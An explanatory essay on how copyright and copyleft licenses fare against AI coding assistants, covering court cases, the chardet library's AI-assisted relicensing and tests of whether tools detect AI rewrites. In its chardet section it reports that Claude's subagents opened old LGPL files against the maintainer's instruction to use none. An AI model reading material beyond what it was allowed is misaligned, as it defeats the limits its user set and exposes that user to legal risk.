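But first they have to prove that the companies agreed to the license. GitHub certainly knew about the licenses, since it hosts them and advises people on which to choose. It could answer that it relied instead on its terms of service, which give it separate rights over users' code. OpenAI could argue that training was fair use, so it never needed the license and never accepted it. Version 3 of the GPL treats modifying or distributing the code as acceptance, because nothing else gives permission to do those things. That reasoning fails if copyright law itself allows the copying.

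A developer who received the code from an assistant has an even better defense against a contract claim, because it is hard to agree to a license you have never seen. Losing the notice therefore weakens an author's contract claim against later users, but the author can still sue them for infringement.

Even if the programmers won, contract damages may be impossible to calculate, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. A court order to add notices might be more useful to them, although code referencing already comes close to what such an order could require.

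The programmers could also try to revive the DMCA claim. They normally had 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, and there is no sign that they did. Without a rehearing request or an extension, their deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case is December 15, 2026.

### Copying for training

Training requires copying code, and whether that copying is lawful is a separate question from whether the model's output is lawful. If training is fair use, the model's developer doesn't need permission for it, and a license can't restrict it through copyright.

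American courts disagree about whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. In 2025 a federal judge in California held that Meta's training on books was fair use. The authors asked to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence, a startup, to train a legal research tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that the company planned to ask the full court to reconsider.

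The Third Circuit stressed that the ROSS case wasn't about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. ROSS's product found legal material and didn't write new text. The decision may still help programmers who can show that an assistant competes with the code it learned from, for example if a company asks an assistant for its own version of a library instead of buying a commercial license for the original.

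### Europe

A German court has found that memorized text infringed copyright without needing to find that anyone removed a notice. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs, largely word for word, in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics because users could extract them. It found that the output infringed copyright too, and that OpenAI was responsible, not the person who typed the prompt.

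EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. The Munich court accepted that this exception could cover copies made while preparing training data, but did not think it covered a lasting copy inside the model, because such a copy goes beyond analysis and interferes with the owner's right to sell the work. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

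On this reasoning, a model that can reproduce Quake's `Q_rsqrt` contains a copy of it, even if nobody ever asks for the function. But a short function may be too technical to protect, whereas song lyrics are clearly creative. The court's view of responsibility would still favor programmers, because someone who asks for a fast way to calculate a square root has done even less to cause the copying than someone who asks for a song by name.

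A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of models in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that an image model wasn't an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. The facts differed, since the Munich case involved lyrics that the model could repeat. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the EU rules. In 2025, a Hungarian court referred questions to it about chatbots and news articles in *Like Company v. Google*.

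European courts also enforce open-source licenses through copyright. In 2022, France's highest civil court let the developer of a GPL-licensed library sue the telecom company Orange for infringement, after lower courts had limited it to a contract claim. A Paris appeals court awarded the developer damages in 2024.

German law also gives authors the right to be credited for their work, so EFF's point that Congress never created a general right of attribution doesn't carry over to Germany. A German programmer whose code an assistant reproduces could demand credit without showing that anyone removed a notice, as long as the copied code is original enough for copyright protection.

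## What force do restrictive licenses keep when AI writes or rewrites the code?

After *Doe v. GitHub*, copyright infringement is the main claim left to an author whose code an assistant reproduces. But a restrictive license has force only if someone can notice the copying. Writing a replacement must also be harder than following the license, or anyone who dislikes the terms will write one. And new code must be protected by copyright, because otherwise there is nothing to license. Copyleft projects took these three conditions for granted for more than thirty years. A dispute over a small Python library in March 2026 put all three in doubt.

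### The chardet rewrite

Chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that a program can display it correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over the library the next year. People now download it about 130 million times a month. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which comes with every copy of the language, but the LGPL ruled that out. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the license if he could.

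In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet under the MIT License. He had rewritten it in five days with Anthropic's Claude, keeping its name and public interface so that existing programs could switch without changes. The new version was much faster and more accurate. Two days later Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub to argue that Blanchard had no right to change the license after "ample exposure" to the old code, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave him no additional rights.

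Blanchard then published a detailed account with transcripts of every session. He had told Claude to start from an empty repository and use no LGPL or GPL code, but chardet was already in Claude's training data. When he asked Claude to describe the old version from memory, it explained the architecture in detail, with some mistakes, such as made-up names for values that have no names in the source code.

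Claude also read some of the old code during the rewrite. In his summary, Blanchard mentions three sessions in which Claude's subagents, the helpers it starts for parts of a task, read old code despite his instructions. His full log lists five sessions in which Claude opened old files, mostly because he had asked it to. Most of these files were his own work, such as a list that sorts encodings by era.

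The most serious case was `universaldetector.py`, a 567-line file that the subagents fetched on their own while checking how some old settings behaved. Claude had already finished the new detection engine by then. Git, which records who changed each line, attributes 510 of the file's lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim.

Blanchard compared the new version with the old ones using JPlag and a second plagiarism detector, Copydetect.

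| Version 7.0.0 compared with | JPlag, average | JPlag, highest | Copydetect, average | Copydetect, highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Version 6.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| Version 1.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

JPlag found only three matches with version 6.0.0, totaling 47 tokens. They were import statements, command-line setup and a false alarm. The 59% match is for a three-line file that starts the program. Copydetect also found a 10% match between the main detector files, which share a table of equivalent encodings and a way of counting empty bytes. Blanchard considers the table and the counting method to be facts or obvious solutions.

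JPlag's average similarity scores are limited evidence because they can be low even when code was copied. Blanchard carried the detection code over unchanged from version 5.2.0 to 6.0.0, but he also added so much unrelated material that the average was only 3.3%. The highest score for that pair was 80%, which did reveal the shared code. The highest score for version 7.0.0, 1.30%, is therefore more useful than its average, and it is still very low.

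### How close was it to a clean-room rewrite?

In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Compaq cloned the IBM PC's built-in software this way in 1982. According to a developer's message to the Linux kernel mailing list, *Re: LLM based rewrites*, someone must also certify that the second team has never seen the code, and all communication between the teams must be open to audit.

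| | Clean-room rewrite | Chardet 7.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the original | A separate team | Blanchard, its maintainer for over a decade |
| Who writes the new code | People who have never seen the original | Claude, which trained on it |
| Access to the original during the work | None | Several files |
| Record of the work | Complete and open to audit | Published transcripts |

Blanchard calls his process an approximation of a clean room. It met only the last condition, though few companies would publish as much as he did.

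Copyright forbids copying, and a clean room is one way to prove that nobody copied, though the law doesn't require one. An author who can't prove copying directly usually has to show that the other side had access to the work and that the two versions share substantial protected expression. A clean-room team can win by showing that it had no access. Blanchard can't show that, so his case depends on how similar the code is.

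The same will be true of most AI rewrites. A developer who asks a model to replace a popular open-source library can rarely show that the model wasn't trained on it. The developer could show this if the model's training data were fully published and excluded the library and all its copies.

### Does the LGPL still apply to chardet?

Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, doesn't think, on the evidence so far, that the new version of chardet has to stay under that license. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this analysis is probably right. Willison also leans toward Blanchard's side but finds both sides credible.

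Corbet explains why code with low similarity to an original may still derive from it. If an AI had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, a plagiarism detector would find little in common, but most people would still say the translation derived from the original. Courts can compare the structure of two programs as well as their text. Under a test from the 1992 case *Computer Associates v. Altai*, they first set aside the parts that copyright doesn't protect, then compare what remains.

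Blanchard's best argument is that the structure changed too. The old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own confidence score. The new one passes the text through 12 steps that rule encodings out. A translation would have kept the old design. He also found similar techniques in encoding detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM, which suggests that the task leads programmers to them. He is not a neutral judge of his own work, though, and no court has compared the two versions.

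The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the LGPL, has been more cautious. According to Feedbagel's brief summary of the foundation's licensing work, *FSF Examines Licensing Implications of Large Language Models for Free Software*, the foundation is still examining whether AI-generated code derives from the training data.

The dispute hadn't reached a court by mid-2026, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), and there is no sign of a lawsuit since. If Pilgrim sued, the case would be expensive and its result uncertain. His claim might also be narrow, because git attributes only 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0 to him, and much of what he wrote was a port of Mozilla's code. Blanchard has since replaced the MIT License with 0BSD, a permissive license that doesn't require a notice.

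Much of the anger was about Blanchard keeping the library's name. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected if he had released the same code as a new library called, say, "detectchar". Because the name stayed the same, many projects will have received the new license with a routine update. Blanchard wanted users to get the faster version without switching libraries. But if a court decided that the LGPL still applied, everyone who relied on the new license would have a legal problem they hadn't chosen.

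### Can anyone detect a rewrite?

People knew about the chardet rewrite because Blanchard announced it. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing tools could recognize AI rewrites that nobody had announced. The benchmark uses 282 real software projects and rewritten versions that pass tests of the original's behavior. Some rewrites are in a different programming language.

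The tools had two tasks. In the first, they scored 1,128 pairs of projects with a shared origin, along with pairs of independent projects from the same field. The usual measure of how well a tool does this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the second, the tools had to pick the source of each of 229 rewrites from 20 candidates.

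The table shows six of the eight tools that could process the whole benchmark. In the last column, a tool gets credit only if it ranks the true source first and scores the rewrite as more similar to that source than independent projects in the same field are.

| Tool | What it compares | AUROC | True source ranked first | First, and closer than independent code |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Character 5-gram | Short runs of characters | 0.412 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
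| Token TF–IDF | Weighted counts of tokens | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| AST surrogate | Structure of the code | 0.558 | 5% | 1% |
| CodeBERT | Neural network's summary of the code | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Neural network's summary of the code | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| UniXcoder | Neural network's summary of the code | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |

A random guess would find the right source 5% of the time, so UniXcoder clearly detected some trace of the original code. But an author who accuses a company of copying needs the evidence in the last column, because two programs written independently for the same job often look alike. By that standard, even the best tool identified the source of only one rewrite in 50.

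False alarms are just as big a problem. GraphCodeBERT scored 10.4% of the related pairs and 5.8% of the unrelated ones as closer than independent code. If an author checked 1,000 similar projects and 100 of them were rewrites, the tool would flag about 10 of the rewrites and 52 of the 900 others at those rates.

Translation into another language made detection harder, but detection was still weak when the original and the rewrite were both in Java. UniXcoder's AUROC rose to 0.834 in that case, yet it rated only 9% of the related pairs as closer than independent code. Five specialized clone detectors could process only part of the benchmark, and the best one ranked the true source first in 31% of the cases it could process.

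Hu and colleagues caution that other tools might do better. They also didn't test evidence from outside the code, such as session logs, emails or a developer's own announcement. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but an author first needs enough evidence to bring a case.

In these results, AI rewrites often look no closer to their source than independent code does, so a low similarity score like Blanchard's can't show that a program was written independently. The score still helps him legally, because copyright protects the expression in the old code, not its role as a starting point. For the same reason, some of the rewrites in the benchmark may be lawful.

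### What does a rewrite cost now?

Copyleft has always had a way out, since anyone may write a new program that does the same job. Hatta argues that the licenses worked because this was too expensive. We can write the choice facing a company as a comparison of costs. Rewriting pays if

*R* + *M* + *pL* < *C*

where *R* is the cost of writing the replacement, *M* the cost of maintaining it, *p* the chance of losing a lawsuit, *L* what losing would cost, and *C* the cost of following the license.

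AI has sharply reduced *R*. Blanchard estimates that rewriting chardet by hand would have taken him months. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how he moved a much larger program, Bun, which runs JavaScript, to the Rust programming language. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

Bun was Sumner's own project, so he could translate it directly from the source code. Someone who did the same with another person's GPL program would probably create a derivative work, which the GPL covers. To avoid that, a company has to reproduce the program's function without copying its expression, which takes more design work and checking than a direct translation.

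A quick rewrite may also contain security flaws that are only found later. *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (eordano, 2026) describes how one engineer at Cloudflare used AI to build a replacement for Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, in a week. Security researchers then found dozens of vulnerabilities in the replacement.

Meeker thinks rewriting a copyleft library is usually not worthwhile because of the maintenance. The company that rewrites it has to fix its own bugs from then on, and few outsiders will trust its version or contribute to it. She says this nearly always costs more than following the license. AI may lower maintenance costs too, but the company still loses the fixes and testing that a large group of users provides. Chardet was unusual because its own maintainer did the rewrite and kept all the users.

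Small libraries that rarely change are the most exposed, since *M* is low for them. Hatta expects copyleft to lose its force one library at a time, until only the largest systems keep the protection that high costs once gave everyone. His examples of software that would once have taken years to rewrite include readline, a GPL library for editing typed commands. Ronacher, the programmer who recorded Copilot reciting Quake's square-root function, says he has already started a replacement for readline because of its license.

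### Who owns code that AI wrote?

FSFE concludes that code written entirely by AI has no copyright in most countries, because copyright requires a human author. Such code is in the public domain, and putting the GPL on it has no legal effect.

The US Copyright Office asked for human authorship as early as 1965 and confirmed this in a January 2025 report on AI. According to FSFE's summary of the report, writing prompts isn't enough to make someone an author. A prompt supplies an idea, and the model determines how to express it, which is why the same prompt can produce different code each time. Revising the prompt many times doesn't help, because copyright protects original expression, not effort.

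FSFE compares this to *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, in which a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed instructions. The courts treated the instructions as ideas and the sculptor as an author.

A programmer who works with AI can still own part of the result:

- code the programmer wrote and then asked the AI to correct, as long as the original expression is still recognizable;
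- original changes the programmer made to the AI's output;
- the selection and arrangement of the parts, if a person made those choices creatively.

The Copyright Office applied the last rule to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. The author kept the copyright in her text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. Similarly, a programmer who designs a system and has AI write each function may own the overall design but not the functions. Another company could then freely copy a single function, but not the entire program.

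Copyright rules for AI-generated work vary by country. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements for creating it, though British courts haven't yet applied this rule to language models. Ukraine has a separate right for computer-generated works. A court in Munich refused to protect three AI-generated logos but left open whether repeated prompting could make someone an author. The same AI-generated function might therefore be protected in the United Kingdom but free to copy in the United States.

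These rules matter much more for copyleft projects than for permissive ones. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (Tran, 2026) describes a double bind for AI rewrites like chardet. If the new code derives from the old, releasing it under the MIT License violates the LGPL. If the AI created something new, the code may have no copyright, in which case the MIT License has no effect. But anyone who only wants to put chardet in a closed product would be happy with public-domain code. A copyleft project has more to lose, because a competitor could take its AI-written functions without sharing anything in return.

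In practice, a competitor would have to know which functions those are, and FSFE says it is next to impossible to tell whether a given line came from a person or a model. Someone who guesses wrong infringes copyright. But a project that sues may have to prove which parts people wrote, and the disclosure rules that many projects now have could help the defendant. An "Assisted-by" line, for example, marks code that the project may not own. FSFE therefore advises developers to document their own contribution as well.

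AI-written code can also infringe someone else's copyright, even if it has no copyright protection itself. If a model closely reproduces a GPL-licensed function, the original author's rights and the GPL still apply. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, reports that people on social media now tell AI artists that they will copy the artists' work because nobody owns it. A programmer who copies AI-written code on the same assumption may be copying a person's copyrighted code.

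Established copyleft projects will probably feel these effects slowly. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* points out that people mostly use coding assistants to change existing code. Changes to copyleft code have to follow the same license. The older human-written code also stays protected, so a competitor still can't take the whole program without following its license. That protection weakens only as AI-written code replaces the human-written code.

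### Is copyleft becoming unenforceable?

Hatta thinks copyleft has no effective defense against AI rewriting. An author may not notice the copying, and may be unable to prove it or afford a lawsuit against a large company. Hatta notes that no court has approved such a rewrite. But a company doesn't need a court's approval if nobody sues, so his argument depends more on the difficulty of enforcing the license than on the law.

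Meeker also thinks copyleft is dying, but she describes a long decline that began well before chardet. If she's right, AI is speeding up that decline, and the loss of copyleft won't matter to projects whose developers never cared about it. Software Freedom Conservancy, which enforces the GPL, warns against concluding that AI has ruined copyleft while so many legal questions are open.

Ronacher is more interested in what people gain. He agrees that the GPL depends on copyright and on rewriting being hard, and that rewriting now takes almost no effort. But he says AI tools can also recreate closed programs that their makers have abandoned. Hatta describes a stronger version of this argument from Stefano Maffulli, who believes that AI finally gives ordinary users the freedom the GPL promised. The GPL lets everyone change a program, but until recently only programmers could do it.

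That helps someone who depends on a program that nobody maintains. It does less for the buyer of a television whose maker has replaced a GPL program with a closed rewrite. Under the GPL, the buyer could have demanded the source code and learned exactly what the television does. An AI tool might help the buyer investigate the television, but this would take more work and give a less certain answer. Hatta also points out that most users would depend on the company that runs the AI, which can change its terms or withdraw the service.

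Copyright still covers close copies, and Cuadron and Gupta found that some current models can produce them when given the opening of existing code. A company that asks a model for a rewrite and doesn't check the result could easily ship recognizable GPL code. Checking isn't very expensive, though, so this risk falls mostly on careless companies.

Most reuse is simpler than a rewrite. People often copy whole files unchanged, and companies have shipped entire GPL programs such as BusyBox. Copyleft keeps nearly all of its legal force in those cases. It has lost much more of that force against companies willing to pay for a careful rewrite of a small library, and larger libraries are becoming worth rewriting.

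### New licenses and other remedies

Some authors have tried to restrict training on their code. The instructions for Remind, a reminder program under version 2 of the GPL, prohibited training a model on the code unless all the model's output was under that license too. Remind's developer, who posts on the news site LWN as dskoll (2026), wanted to discourage "copyleft washing". Fontana, posting as rfontana (2026), replied in *Is it free software?* that this condition probably made the license different from the ordinary GPL, and that the program might not count as free software.

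Another reader, NYKevin (2026), argued that a blanket ban plainly conflicts with the freedoms to modify software and share the result. For example, someone might train a model on a single program and release the output under that program's license, and the GPL's supporters should have no reason to oppose this.

The developer then softened the text, which now says that if a model is a derivative work of Remind and fair use doesn't apply, people may distribute the model only under the GPL. Fontana found this acceptable, but the new wording adds almost nothing, since the GPL would apply in that case anyway.

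Even a strict ban on training would have large gaps. It can't be enforced through copyright where training is fair use. If it is added to version 3 of the GPL, anyone who receives the program may remove it. It also doesn't stop an agent from reading the code during a task, as Claude did with parts of chardet.

A more ambitious idea is to extend copyleft from the code to the model. *Хватит халявы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a proposal by scholars to make companies with closed models follow open-source rules. Such a license would face the same fair use problem, and an author would have to prove that a company had trained on the code. It might also be impossible to follow. If one project required all of a model's output to be under version 2 of the GPL and another required version 3, a company that trained a model on both couldn't comply with both.

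Software Freedom Conservancy recommends putting a copyleft license on AI-assisted work for now, and it plans to help develop one that suits AI output. Using a copyleft license takes developers little effort and protects whatever parts a person wrote. But if FSFE is right about the AI-generated parts, no license can protect them, however well drafted.

Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs, took a similar step in November 2026 by moving from the MIT License to the GPL. According to *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), makers of commercial clones had copied unfinished code, left out the credits and used AI tools to disguise what they had taken. The developers noticed, so people who know their code well may be able to recognize disguised copies even though the tools in Launder-Bench failed to.

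The GPL gives Asahi a claim against companies that openly build closed products on its future code. It helps less against disguised copying, because the MIT License already required people to keep copyright and license notices, and someone who hides the origin of MIT code can do the same with GPL code.

Some developers may stop publishing their source code, but that no longer prevents cloning. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* reports that the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build open-source replacements for seven closed-source Adobe programs, including Photoshop. The replacements are early and incomplete, so closed source still offers some protection. But a copyleft project that closed its code would give up the sharing its license was meant to preserve, and the versions already published would stay public.

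Hatta would replace copyleft with reproducible builds, which let anyone confirm that a finished program or AI model came from the stated source code and data. Such builds would reveal much about how a company made its software, but they would help an author whose code someone else has rewritten only if the rewriter had to publish the source code and data and listed the original code among them.

Other communities rely on their own rules. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that members of Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to ban "vibe-coded" projects. A host can enforce such a rule without going to court, but the owner of a banned project can move it to another site. Weinberg (2026) suggests learning from open source hardware, whose designers have long shared work that copyright protects only in part. Their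 example shows that people will share work without strong legal rights, but it doesn't show that others will share back.

### What is left for ethical-use licenses?

Ethical-use restrictions also depend on copyright, and AI weakens them in some of the same ways. A rewrite can drop a ban on certain uses along with the old code, and code with no copyright can't carry such a ban.

Even before AI coding assistants, violations of ethical-use restrictions were harder to detect than violations of the GPL. A GPL developer can sometimes find their program inside a product that a company sells. Someone who breaks an ethical-use restriction may run the program privately and never distribute it, so the developer would have no copy to examine, even with better tools for recognizing rewritten code.

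Cheap rewriting mainly changes what law-abiding companies do, since anyone willing to ignore the license has no reason to pay for a rewrite. A company with careful lawyers may prefer a rewrite to checking every customer against a list of forbidden uses. This harms nobody directly if the company's own use is harmless, but if it publishes the replacement under the MIT License, the next user gets the same functions without those restrictions.

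Ronacher's argument is also less convincing for ethical-use restrictions. Users who lose the GPL's protection may at least gain the ability to rewrite closed programs for themselves, but the people an ethical-use restriction is meant to protect often don't use the software. For example, a union organizer whose employer tracks her with software gains nothing when that software becomes easier to rewrite.

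Contracts are the most promising legal tool left, because they can bind people who agree to them even if the code has no copyright. A company that runs a program or model on its own servers can make customers accept use restrictions and cut off those who break them. The restrictions don't bind someone who builds a replacement without agreeing to them. This approach also requires keeping control of the software, which most open-source developers don't want to do.

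AI companies can also refuse to help with certain tasks. Walled Culture cites reports from late October 2026 that Claude Code had started to block some reverse engineering when running Opus 5.5. Such a refusal takes effect immediately, without a lawsuit. But the AI company rather than the code's author decides what to refuse, and users can switch to a model that anyone can download and run.
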